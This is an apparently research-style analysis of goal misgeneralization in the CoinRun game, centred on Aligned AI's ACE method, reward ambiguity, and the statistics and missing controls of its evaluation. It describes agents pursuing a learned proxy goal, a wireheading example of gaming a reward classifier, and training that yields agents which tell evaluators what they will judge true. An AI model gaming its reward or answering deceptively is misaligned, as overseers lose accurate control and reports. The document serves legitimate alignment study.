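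Skalse and colleagues prove that a learner that sees every trajectory possible from the starting states, along with its exact return, can determine the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state that equals zero at the starting states. These terms cancel across successive steps, so the returns stay the same. This ambiguity is harmless because potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

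The other change causes the problem, because it can assign any reward to a transition that cannot occur in training. Suppose the fixed-coin levels form one environment, and let $x$ be the reward for touching a coin on a ledge and $y$ the reward for reaching an end wall that has no coin. Neither event happens in training. Setting $x = 10$ and $y = 0$ gives the intended goal, and $x = 0$ and $y = 10$ gives the proxy. Setting both to 10 is also consistent with training, as is a reward function that punishes the agent for touching a coin on a ledge. More training on fixed-coin levels will never rule out any of these reward functions, however many skills the agent uses.

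Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible when the training and deployment environments have very different reachable states. The learned reward then depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias. They also show that ambiguity is not a problem if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment where they are used. For example, an agent that will only play fixed-coin levels can have either goal, because both lead to the same behaviour there.

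For some kinds of data, the ambiguity is worse, because it can matter even when training and deployment share all their states. Suppose a jump lands on a platform half the time and falls short half the time, and the learner knows only that the jump is worth 5 on average. Landing could be worth 10 and falling 0, or the other way round. If the jump succeeds 90% of the time in deployment, it is worth 9 under the first reading and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics differ, the average reward for an action can take any value in the new environment. This affects methods that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. CoinRun's learner sees the reward for each step, so the reward is ambiguous only for events that never happen in training.

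*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar limit applies to training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. It proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. The agent could instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge to be true. Such training may still produce an honest agent, just as training on fixed-coin levels might still produce a coin-seeker.

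### What a method would need

Separating the goals requires levels on which they lead to different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing ambiguity by combining data from several environments, and later work on learning rewards from experts does this. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies experts who pursue the same hidden reward under different dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose where to collect the next demonstrations by how much they would reduce uncertainty about the reward, and so need significantly fewer. In CoinRun, one demonstration with the coin on a ledge would do more to separate the goals than any number with the coin at the end.

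If the new levels come without demonstrations or rewards, something learned in training has to constrain behaviour on them. SMERL's return condition can't do this. A reward hypothesis can, because it assigns a reward to any state, including those on unlabelled levels, and an agent trained on it has to earn that reward. For example, standing in column 2 earns nothing under "get the coin" or "reach the end". This is a reason to learn several reward hypotheses instead of several policies, as Armstrong and colleagues did. The constraint is only useful if the hypotheses are good, though, and a function that rewards climbing ledges also fits the training rewards. To avoid such functions, the method needs an inductive bias towards features that already mattered in training, such as the coin and the wall.

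Finally, someone still has to choose among the policies, however many there are. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that the skills found by maximising mutual information do not include an optimal one for every possible reward function, but are a good starting point for further learning once a reward is available. SMERL needs only one rewarded episode per skill to choose, but if it has five skills that all go right, the one it chooses will also go right.

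## The 2023 ACE experiment on CoinRun

A method that learns several reward hypotheses needs a way to generate good ones. On 3 December 2021, Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the Oxford company Aligned AI, posted on the forum LessWrong asking for references to published methods that could do this. He offered \$50 for the first relevant reference and \$100 for the best. Armstrong (2021), in *\$100/\$50 rewards for good references*, used CoinRun as his example. He wanted a neural network design that would generate both the coin reward and the move-right reward from the game data alone. He would also accept a design that produced two independent policies, since he could test those by putting the coin in the middle of a level.

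Armstrong ruled out two easier answers, both of which depend on a list written by someone who has already thought of the coin. A Bayesian learner could start with a long list of reward functions and discard those that don't fit the training rewards, which he considered trivially easy. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, could also work if given a list of features that included the coin and the right-hand side.

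The \$100 went to a commenter named Oliver Daniels. He pointed to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, whose method trains several reward models and asks a person for more feedback when they disagree. But he doubted that an ordinary ensemble like this would be diverse enough to learn both goals. He wrote that measuring diversity by the models' predictions probably wouldn't help, because a coin model and a wall model predict the same reward throughout training. He thought that comparing the networks' internal representations might work.

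Daniels's objection applies to fixed-coin levels. On a random-coin level the two models would make different predictions, so a method could reward them for disagreeing there. Armstrong's request had mentioned moving the coin only as a way to test finished policies, but in the experiment he and his colleagues eventually ran, the learner used images from random-coin levels to form its hypotheses.

### Model splintering

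Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, Aligned AI's other co-founder, call it model splintering when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in another. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept from the old model to the new one. When the concept is a goal, a preference or a reward function, they call the breakdown value splintering and the solution value extrapolation. In one of their examples, an AI system's reward comes from detectors that measure the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere. If the system tampers with its reward signal, a good reading is no longer evidence of cleaner air.

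They add that the same event can be described as a broken correlation between concepts that stay the same. This fits CoinRun better, because a coin on a ledge is still recognisably a coin and the end wall is still a wall. The training rewards don't show which of them was the goal.

In 2022, Armstrong discussed these ideas with the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He said that some concepts have one clear successor, as energy did when physicists moved from Newton's mechanics to relativity, while others have several. For example, the everyday idea of temperature led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold something feels.

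Armstrong also described what his team had learned from image classifiers. In one example, each training image shows one digit above another, with a zero above a zero labelled "zero" and a one above a one labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use any of hundreds, because every piece of every curve is enough to classify the image. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful distinction is between left and right. The unlabelled data therefore determines which extrapolations are worth considering.

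In CoinRun, the experimenters therefore supply part of the answer when they choose the unlabelled levels. Random-coin levels move the coin but leave the wall where it was, which separates the coin from everything else that marks the end of a level. This helps the algorithm much less than a list of features would, since nobody tells it what a coin is, but it does direct the algorithm to the right disagreement. Armstrong told Filan that his team had considered starting with CoinRun but chose image classification because it seemed easier and had potential commercial applications.

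Filan questioned whether anything picks out the correct extrapolation. His example was the Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions that keeps getting longer. For any goal, there is a rival goal that matches it until the blockchain reaches some future length and then becomes its opposite. All the evidence so far fits both goals, and the blockchain reaches a new length nearly every day.

Armstrong accepted that splintering happens constantly and that the space of possible extrapolations is huge, but said the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. A goal that reverses for no reason is more complex than one that doesn't, and people's other values show no such reversals. Most people, if asked, would also say they don't want their values to reverse. He compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, since any prediction about the physical world has similar rivals.

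He also said he didn't want to rely too much on complexity. A preference for simplicity helps to exclude goals that reverse, but in CoinRun it also favours the proxy over the coin, because going right is probably the simpler goal for an agent to learn.

### Two hypotheses from fifty levels

Armstrong and colleagues started their ACE agent on fixed-coin levels, where it received the true reward. This gave it a record of which situations earned a reward and which didn't. Each data point consisted of the last two frames of the game, with a bar along the top whose shade of grey encoded the agent's action. They used two frames because the character has momentum, and a single frame of it in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling.

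The agent then explored 50 random-coin levels, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. That is at most 2,500 steps, compared with the 200 million used to train the standard agent. Armstrong and colleagues state that the agent received no explicit or implicit reward information on these levels.

Fifty steps probably cover all of a short level but only the beginning of a long one. The saved images would therefore often show a coin far from any end wall, which separates the two goals. An end wall without a coin would also separate them, but it would appear less often because the agent would have to reach it first.

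The claim that there was no implicit information depends on whether the algorithm could tell when episodes ended, which Armstrong and colleagues don't describe. Touching the coin normally ends a CoinRun episode, and during training an episode that ended early without a death had earned the reward. If the saved images from a random-coin level stopped just as the character touched a coin, that would be a clue to the intended goal. The experimenters could easily have removed this clue, for example by hiding episode endings from the algorithm.

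The ACE algorithm then compared the saved images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from the fixed-coin levels and produced two reward hypotheses, $R_0$ and $R_1$. $R_0$ corresponded to going right and $R_1$ to getting the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues don't explain how the algorithm got from the comparison to the two hypotheses, or why it didn't produce more. They describe ACE as a proprietary algorithm that uses unlabelled data and diversification and is "model-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on a particular kind of network. They give no loss function or network design for the reward hypotheses. They also don't report how many times they ran the procedure, so it's unclear whether ACE finds the coin every time or sometimes produces a pair such as "go right" and "climb ledges".

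In their survey of related work, Armstrong and colleagues mention two methods but don't say whether ACE resembles either. Lee and colleagues' method penalises classifiers for giving statistically related answers on unlabelled data. The other method penalises models whose gradients are aligned, to make them rely on different features, which is closer to Daniels's suggestion of comparing what happens inside the networks.

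### Averaging the hypotheses

With two hypotheses and no way to choose between them, an agent can try to satisfy both. Armstrong and colleagues built a "prudent" agent that maximises the average,

$$R_{\text{prudent}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_0 + R_1).$$

Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end are then each worth 1/2. Suppose the coin is 30 steps from the start, the end wall is 100 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.999. An agent that takes the coin on its way to the wall earns

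$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.999^{30} + 0.999^{100}) \approx 0.94,$$

while one that runs past the coin and stays at the wall earns about 0.45.

If touching the coin ends the episode, the best plan changes. An agent that takes the coin first earns only 0.49, because it never reaches the wall, while one that runs to the wall and then goes back 70 steps for the coin earns about 0.87. The prudent agent would therefore go to the wall first and return for the coin, risking death on a longer route. Armstrong and colleagues don't say whether episodes continued after the coin, so it isn't clear which of these behaviours their reward encouraged.

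In the interview, Armstrong called this kind of conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method". He suggested taking the logarithm of each candidate's value before adding them, which heavily penalizes neglecting any one candidate. The CoinRun agent used a plain average, so doing twice as well on one hypothesis can fully make up for failing on the other.

Filan pointed out that no combination helps when two candidates reward opposite things, and Armstrong agreed that the approach doesn't really work for strictly opposed values. CoinRun could easily produce this problem. Suppose the algorithm had also returned a third hypothesis that gives 1 for a coin at the right-hand end and −1 for a coin anywhere else, which fits every training reward. On a level with the coin on a ledge, it cancels $R_1$, so the coin has an average value of zero and reaching the end has an average value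 of 1/3. An agent that maximised this average would go right without detouring for the coin. The prudent agent's behaviour can only be as good as the hypotheses it averages allow, and here it had just two, which didn't conflict.

### One bit from a person

Instead of averaging, the ACE agent asks a person which of two images shows success, each image being typical of a high score under one of the hypotheses. The person picks the image for $R_1$, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on random-coin levels, 0.05% of the standard agent's training, using its own estimate of $R_1$ as the reward. After this training, it got the coin more often than the prudent agent, which in turn did better than the standard agent.

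Armstrong and colleagues write that ACE "uses no new reward information in the new environment". This is true of the game, which never rewarded the agent on a random-coin level, but the person's answer is information about the reward that isn't in the training data. It has the same role as the few labels Lee and colleagues used to choose between classifiers. Without that answer, nothing in the procedure favours the coin over the wall.

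One bit from a person is enough because the algorithm has already reduced the possibilities to two, but the person must be able to tell from an image what made its score high. An image of the character touching a coin in mid-level is easy to interpret. An image of a coin beside the end wall would fit both hypotheses.

Armstrong told Filan that asking a human to choose is a practical stopgap for current systems and ultimately won't work for more advanced ones. He considers getting the right extrapolation among the candidates one of the bigger challenges, and more important than the human choice, because it solves most of the problem. By that standard, the main result of the CoinRun experiment is that the algorithm produced $R_1$ at all, and Armstrong and colleagues kept this step proprietary.

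The ACE agent had a different goal from the standard agent, but it also had 100,000 extra steps of training on random-coin levels, which complicates the comparison. Giving the standard agent the same extra training with $R_0$ as its reward would have shown the effect of the training alone, but Armstrong and colleagues don't report such an agent. The extra training is unlikely to explain the videos and images of the ACE agent going back for a coin it had passed, because an agent trained to go right has no reason to turn around.

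### Can the agent choose for itself?

*A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023), published in *Fortune*, gives a different account of how the agent chose. In its account, ACE detects differences between the training data and the new data, forms two hypotheses about its objective, and tests which one best accounts for the new data. It repeats this until it finds an objective that fits. The article doesn't mention a person choosing between images.

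The random-coin levels had no rewards, so an image of a coin on a ledge fit both hypotheses equally well. The agent could test whether the hypotheses disagreed about the image, but not which one was right. Armstrong and colleagues write in a footnote that the agent will ultimately be able to choose between the hypotheses itself, but they leave this to later papers.

Kahn also reports that the agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different places, and that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many. The company wanted the system to find the right objective the first time it met unfamiliar data. A single level with the coin on a ledge could reveal the disagreement, but the agent would still need a reason to prefer the coin.

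A reader who replied to Armstrong's online announcement of the result argued that a sufficiently capable agent wouldn't need a special algorithm. In the reader's view, an AI system that can do scientific research must be able to form competing hypotheses and design experiments to distinguish them. On seeing a coin in the wrong place, it would notice that its past rewards fit two goals and give them roughly equal probability. It could then try pursuing each goal, or ask a person, and update until it was reasonably sure. The reader concluded that such a system is unlikely to misgeneralize seriously, and that a system without this ability can't improve itself much and so is less dangerous, except in cases such as when it controls weapons.

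The suggestion to try each goal works only if the environment reveals the reward. In the ACE experiment it didn't, so the agent had to ask a person. The argument also assumes that the system is uncertain about its goal and wants to find out what the designer meant. But the standard CoinRun agent has learned to go right, and seeing a coin on a ledge doesn't give it a reason to reconsider. A much more capable system could understand that its designers wanted the coin and still go right, if going right was the goal it had learned. ACE adds a procedure that keeps both goals available until someone chooses, instead of relying on the agent to become uncertain by itself.

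### Replications and later work

A web search found no replication of the CoinRun experiment, no release of its code, and no later run of a diversification method on CoinRun or Maze, though it could have missed a small project. Kahn reported in 2023 that a patent for ACE was pending.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published a loss function for ACE in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, again noting that a patent was pending. The first author shares a name with the commenter who won Armstrong's \$100. The paper cites goal misgeneralization as one reason for the work but focuses on classifiers that sort images or text into two categories. It also describes ACE as a class of algorithms, so the published version may differ from the one that ran on CoinRun.

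Someone repeating the CoinRun experiment could start from this loss function, but it doesn't directly apply. A classifier's two answers are equally easy to assign, whereas rewards in CoinRun are rare. An episode can last hundreds of steps and has at most one rewarded moment. The experimenter would have to decide how to balance rewarded and unrewarded images, and how many of the 2,500 saved steps the two hypotheses should disagree about. If the algorithm forces too much disagreement, the hypotheses may differ over images where nothing relevant happens.

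## How success on CoinRun was judged

Armstrong and colleagues measured success by the coin rate, the percentage of 50,000 random-coin levels in which an agent got the coin.

| Agent | Coin rate | Points above the baseline | Levels without the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves right | 55.50% | 0 | 44.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 40.87% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 34.58% |
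| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 | 28.30% |

The paper describes the ACE agent's result as a "more than four-fold improvement" over the standard agent. The figure comes from dividing 16.20 by 3.63, which gives about 4.5, but the ACE agent collected only about 21% more coins than the standard agent and missed about 31% fewer.

The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 58%, the same two agents would show a twelve-fold improvement, and with a baseline of 33%, only a 1.5-fold improvement. The gap of 12.57 points between the two agents is the better number to examine because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

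### Coins collected by accident

A baseline is still necessary, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it. The baseline agent ignores everything on the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, yet it got the coin in more than half the levels. Without that figure, the standard agent's 59.13% could look like evidence that it usually goes for the coin.

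Kahn said the standard agent was only about 4% better than one acting randomly, but an agent that only moves right is far from random. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested a policy that picks among all of Procgen's actions with equal probability. On CoinRun's easy setting with the coin in its usual place, it earned 3.28 out of 10, so it got the coin in about a third of the levels. Keshari argues that researchers should always measure this random baseline on the same levels and with the same code as the trained agent, and finds that they almost never do. Armstrong and colleagues did report a baseline, and it was harder to beat than random play.

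Langosco and colleagues calculated a different baseline, which was how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scores are quite different from the earlier ones. They add that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed the difference in baselines and considered their scoring method reasonable.

The right-moving baseline has no skill, so a trained agent can beat it by surviving longer and passing more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this plausibly explains the standard agent's 3.63 points. An invisible-coin baseline avoids this problem if the same agent plays with and without a visible coin, because its skill is the same in both cases. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin and ran to the end less often than this baseline, even when every training level had the coin at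 the end. The visible coin may therefore have slightly affected the agent.

The same test would help explain the ACE agent's advantage. If its coin rate fell from 72% to about 60% with the coin invisible, most of the advantage would come from seeing the coin. If the rate stayed near 70%, the agent would instead have learned a route that passes through more of the places where coins appear. Armstrong and colleagues don't report this test.

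### Deaths and wrong goals in one number

Under the coin rate, an agent scores zero on a level whether it dies at the first saw, gets stuck behind a crate or runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues counted failures of skill separately from runs past the coin. Armstrong and colleagues give no such breakdown, so it is unclear how the ACE agent failed in the 28.30% of levels where it missed the coin.

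A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the ACE agent seeks the coin in a share $w$ of levels and succeeds in a share $c$ of those, while in all the others it does as well as the standard agent. Then

$$0.7170 = w\,c + (1-w)\times 0.5913.$$

The published coin rate is consistent with different values of $w$, depending on how often a coin-seeker succeeds. If a coin-seeker succeeds 98% of the time, $w$ is about 32%, so the agent still ignores the coin in about two levels out of three. If it succeeds 80% of the time, $w$ is about 60%. If it succeeds 71.70% of the time, $w$ is 100%, and every remaining failure comes from a lack of skill.

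Estimating $c$ would require training an agent with reward on random-coin levels and testing it on the same kind of level. Armstrong and colleagues report no such agent. Cobbe and colleagues designed the original CoinRun so that existing algorithms could learn to play nearly optimally on all its levels. This suggests that $c$ is high, but the coin in those levels was always at the end.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an agent trained on fixed-coin levels can ask a supervisor which move to make next. The supervisor is another agent, trained with reward on random-coin levels. The paper's charts show both agents' average rewards on random-coin levels, which is the comparison missing from the ACE experiment.

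Even that supervisor falls short of the best achievable score. Trinh and colleagues also used reward on random-coin levels to train a rule that decides at each step which of the two agents acts. The combination did far better than the supervisor alone, so the supervisor must have missed many coins. If ordinary training with reward leaves that much room for improvement, $c$ is probably well below 98%, which makes the ACE agent's score look better.

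The coin rate can also depend on whether the test code draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities or always takes the most likely one. Keshari's CoinRun agents scored 5.72 out of 10 with random draws and 3.57 with the most likely action, a difference of more than 21 percentage points in coin rate. Those agents had only 8 million steps of training, and the difference should shrink as a policy becomes more certain. Armstrong and colleagues don't say which rule they used. The choice matters for the comparison if the ACE agent's extra training made its policy more or less certain than the standard agent's.

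### The levels where the agents behave differently

Armstrong and colleagues also show individual levels, including one where the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the ACE agent goes back for the coin. This difference in behavior is better evidence about the agent's goal than the coin rate, and a gain in skill can't easily explain it, since both agents had already passed the obstacles.

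But Armstrong and colleagues chose this level themselves, and a single episode can't show whether turning back was typical. They could have counted how often each agent passed a coin during the 50,000 test levels and how often it then turned back. If the ACE agent turned back in most of those cases and the standard agent almost never did, the case for a different goal would be strong.

In another level, monsters stand near the coin. The standard agent stays on the left, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the monsters no longer matter to the ACE agent once it has its reward, whereas the standard agent has to get past them. This is plausible, but the level is weaker evidence because the standard agent's getting stuck is a failure of capability. The ACE agent might also have become bolder around monsters during its extra training. Such levels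 raise the ACE agent's coin rate without showing whether the standard agent would have ignored the coin.

### Fifty thousand levels, but how many agents?

With 50,000 levels, chance in the choice of levels hardly affects the results. For a coin rate $p$ measured on $n$ levels, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.717 \times 0.283}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.002,$$

or about 0.2 percentage points. The gap of 12.57 points between the ACE agent and the standard agent is about 40 times its own standard error. Even the standard agent's 3.63 points over the baseline can't be a result of lucky levels.

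This calculation does not measure how much the score would change if someone trained the agents again. Armstrong and colleagues give one score per agent, without the number of training runs or the spread of scores across them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns that comparing single numbers from a few training runs hides this uncertainty, and recommends reporting intervals instead.

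Keshari's results give a rough idea of how much agents might vary. Six CoinRun agents had an average return of 5.72 with a standard error of 0.31, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.76 between agents, or 7.6 points in coin rate. The difference between two such agents picked at random would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, nearly as large as the gap that Armstrong and colleagues found. Agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels probably vary much less than Keshari's, which trained briefly on 200 levels and used two network designs. Still, the comparison shows that a second and third training run would be more useful than most of the 50,000 levels.

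By contrast, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested 100 agents on 1,000 levels each in their simplified maze. With 1,000 levels, the standard error of a percentage is at most 1.6 points, small enough to detect a 12-point gap. Testing five ACE agents and five standard agents on 5,000 levels each would take half as many episodes as testing two agents on 50,000 each. It would require more training time, about 30 hours for each standard agent.

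### Missing controls

The most obvious missing control is a standard agent with the same extra training on random-coin levels and "go right" as its reward. The prudent agent is a partial substitute. It used the same two hypotheses as the ACE agent and scored 6.28 points lower, so giving the coin its full weight probably helped. But Armstrong and colleagues don't say how long the prudent agent trained on random-coin levels, and its reward also included the coin.

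The control would probably gain little. With the training settings that Langosco and colleagues list, 100,000 steps allow only a few rounds of collecting data and updating the network, which is not much time to get better at jumping over saws. That is a guess, but running the control to check it would take little compute.

Armstrong and colleagues also didn't compare ACE with a rival method on CoinRun, though they discuss two other diversification methods. If one of those methods, given the same 50 levels and the same human choice, also produced a coin hypothesis, the result would be due to diversification in general and not to anything particular to ACE. An ordinary ensemble of reward models would be a useful comparison for the same reason. Kahn writes that the "previous best AI software" got the coin 59% of the time, but that figure is for the standard agent, whose training included nothing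 to prevent goal misgeneralization.

Trinh and colleagues tested several ways for an agent to decide when to ask for help, based on how uncertain it was or how unusual the image looked. All of them beat an agent that never asked. Adding a control agent that asked at random moments changed the conclusion, because it clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty and did about as well as those based on unusual images. The agents using these methods mostly asked for help at the end wall, after they had already missed the coin, whereas the control agent asked throughout the level.

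### What "held out" meant

The ACE test used new levels and withheld the reward, but it did not introduce a new kind of change. The agent had explored random-coin levels and continued training on them before it was tested on new ones.

The standard agent never saw a coin out of place before the test, which Langosco and colleagues call a zero-shot protocol. Part of the 12.57-point gap may therefore come from the ACE agent's extra information about the test conditions. The result still isn't trivial, because an agent can't learn that the coin is the goal from 2,500 images without rewards. But the experiment only shows that ACE can adapt to a change it has already seen, and doesn't test how the agent would handle a new one.

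How realistic this test is depends on the application. The owner of a warehouse robot could record images in a new building before the robot starts work there. Training the robot there for 100,000 steps is harder to justify if its mistakes could hurt someone.

The true reward can also influence the result through the experimenters, who can see the coin rate even though the agent can't. This would happen if they tried several versions of ACE on random-coin levels and kept the one that got the most coins. Armstrong and colleagues don't describe how they chose ACE's settings. Choosing the settings with one kind of change to the levels and running the final test with another would remove this doubt.

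### Changing something other than the coin's position

The most direct way to improve the test is to add a third kind of level, unlike both the fixed-coin and random-coin levels. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts changes to an environment by whether they affect the starting state, the way actions lead to new states, the reward, or what the agent observes. Moving the coin changes the starting state. A test of ACE could instead change the observations, for example by giving the coin a different colour.

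Procgen has settings that make such tests easy. *ARROW* (2026), a paper on agents that learn one task after another, lists CoinRun variants that remove the decorative backgrounds, use monochrome graphics, or stop the camera from staying centred on the character. An experimenter could let ACE explore ordinary random-coin levels and then test the trained agent on monochrome ones. If the agent still went to the coin, $R_1$ would probably depend on more than the coin's colour.

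A failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent could have lost its skill in the new levels. *Network Randomization* (2019), which also measures coins collected per level played, reports CoinRun agents that did almost perfectly in their training environments and failed in unseen ones. The experimenter should therefore also test an agent trained with reward on random-coin levels, to see how much the new graphics alone reduce the coin rate. The experimenter could also give $R_1$ images from the new levels and check whether it still assigns a high reward to touching the coin, which would test the hypothesis separately from the policy trained on it.

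A reward hypothesis for landing on ledges could raise an agent's coin rate, so agents also need to be tested on levels with empty ledges, which would expose it. One version of Trinh and colleagues' switching rule, which received the fixed-coin agent's internal features instead of the image, performed very well without relying on the coin's position. It called on the supervisor in 13.4% of steps when there was no coin and in only 6.1% when there was one. The calls came mostly near ledges, because many coins in its training levels were on ledges. The supervisor had learned to get coins, so the pair was not ignoring them altogether.

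### Two objects to choose between

In Maze II, the agent had to choose between two objects, which gives clearer evidence than checking whether it touched a single one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek made this test stricter by measuring preference and skill separately. They measured preference as the share of levels in which the agent reached a given object first, and skill as the average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They also removed dead ends from the mazes so that the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other.

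To measure how often an agent reaches an object by accident, they made the second object invisible. An agent on its way to the yellow line still stepped on it about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it. By that standard, the 89% that Langosco and colleagues reported for the yellow gem would be a full preference, although the mazes and the way of counting were different.

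A similar CoinRun level could start the character in the middle, with the coin to the left and the end wall to the right. An agent that always moves right would almost never get the coin, so coins collected by accident would no longer distort the result. Adding a second object, such as a yellow gem, would show whether $R_1$ responds to coins or to any small yellow object. ACE's exploration levels contained only coins, so they could not distinguish these two possibilities.

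### Making the coin cost something

Even an agent that goes left for the coin may do so only because it has nothing else to pursue. The ACE agent that turned back at the wall was in that position, since it had already reached the right-hand end. In a stronger test, the agent has to give something up to get the coin.

Suppose the character reaches a fork. It can go straight to the end wall safely, or it can first fetch the coin from a ledge guarded by a saw, with a probability $p$ of dying on the way. The fork is one-way, so it can't come back later, and the level continues after it touches the coin. Let $v_c$ be the value of the coin to the agent and $v_w$ the value of reaching the wall. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, fetching the coin is worthwhile if

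$$(1-p)(v_c + v_w) > v_w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{v_c}{v_w} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An agent whose only goal is the coin would always make the detour, and one whose only goal is to go right would never make it, however small the risk. The prudent agent gives both goals the same weight, so it should fetch the coin when the risk is below one half and otherwise go straight to the wall. An experimenter could test levels with different risks, find the risk at which an agent stops making the detour, and use it to estimate how much weight the agent gives the coin compared with the wall.

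Real agents don't calculate these values exactly, and an agent that misjudges the saw could turn away from a coin it would otherwise pursue. To check for this, the experimenter could put the same saw on the only route to the end of a fixed-coin level and see how often the agent gets past it. The experimenter should also repeat the detour with an invisible coin, to test whether the agent climbs to the ledge even when it can't see a coin.

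## How the published ACE algorithm finds two concepts in images and text

The ACE algorithm that Daniels and colleagues published in 2025 trains a network with two outputs, called heads. Both heads learn to answer the same yes-or-no question correctly on labelled examples, and training then pushes them to disagree on some unlabelled ones. The paper does not establish what ran on CoinRun, but it describes ACE in enough detail for others to check how it works and where it fails.

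### Smiling faces and the mix rate

Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced HappyFaces, a set of photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so a network can fit the labels using either the face or the word. The unlabelled images also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which the word contradicts the face.

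Armstrong told Filan that images like these were a toy model of wireheading, where an AI system pursues the signal of success instead of success itself. If a system's reward came from a classifier that relies only on the word, the system could earn it by writing "HAPPY" on pictures of unhappy people.

The benchmark requires two classifiers, one for the face and one for the word, and averages their accuracy on images in which all four combinations of face and word are equally common. If both classifiers use the word, one scores 100% and the other 50%, so the average is 75% even though neither has learned to classify the face. Aligned AI reported 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, using a method it had not yet published.

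Readers of the announcement questioned what the benchmark measured. One asked how to stop people from cropping the images to separate the word from the face, and another answered that this would be cheating because it uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. A third thought the task resembled clustering and suggested that a program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups by similarity, then identify the two that also appear in the labelled data. The two ways to assign "happy" and "sad" to the other two groups would give the two classifiers. The commenter added that if this worked badly, two classifiers might not be enough to cover every way the concepts could split. Faces also differ in age, hair and lighting, so sorting by similarity could easily produce four groups unrelated to smiles or words.

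Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, tried the idea on a well-known and probably invented story about a neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather. They trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests without tanks on dark days. It separated the training images perfectly but failed on unlabelled images in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. Aligned AI's algorithm then produced a second classifier. Leask and colleagues could tell that this one detected tanks by looking at the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most. They gave no accuracy figures and left the method to a later paper.

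### Pushing the heads apart

In the 2025 algorithm, let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the two heads assign to "yes" for an example $x$. On labelled data, each head gets the usual penalty for wrong answers. On a batch of $N$ unlabelled examples, the algorithm computes how likely each kind of disagreement is:

$$s_{10}(x) = p_1(x)\,(1-p_2(x)), \qquad s_{01}(x) = (1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x).$$

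It then picks the $k$ examples with the highest $s_{10}$ and the $k$ with the highest $s_{01}$, where

$$k = \lfloor N \bar{r} \rfloor$$

and $\bar{r}$ is a lower bound, chosen by the user, on the share of examples that show that kind of disagreement. The two kinds can have different bounds. Writing $T_{10}$ and $T_{01}$ for the selected examples, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\left[\sum_{x \in T_{10}} -\ln\big(p_1(x)(1-p_2(x))\big) + \sum_{x \in T_{01}} -\ln\big((1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)\big)\right],$$

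where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the disagreement. The algorithm ignores the unlabelled examples it didn't select, so the heads can agree on them at no cost.

Suppose the heads receive four frames from random-coin levels. Head 1 is beginning to respond to the agent touching the coin, and head 2 to the agent being at the right wall.

| Frame | Head 1, "touching the coin" | Head 2, "at the right wall" | $s_{10}$ | $s_{01}$ |
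|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At a coin beside the wall | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 2. At a coin on a ledge | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 3. At a wall with no coin | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 4. Running in mid-level | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

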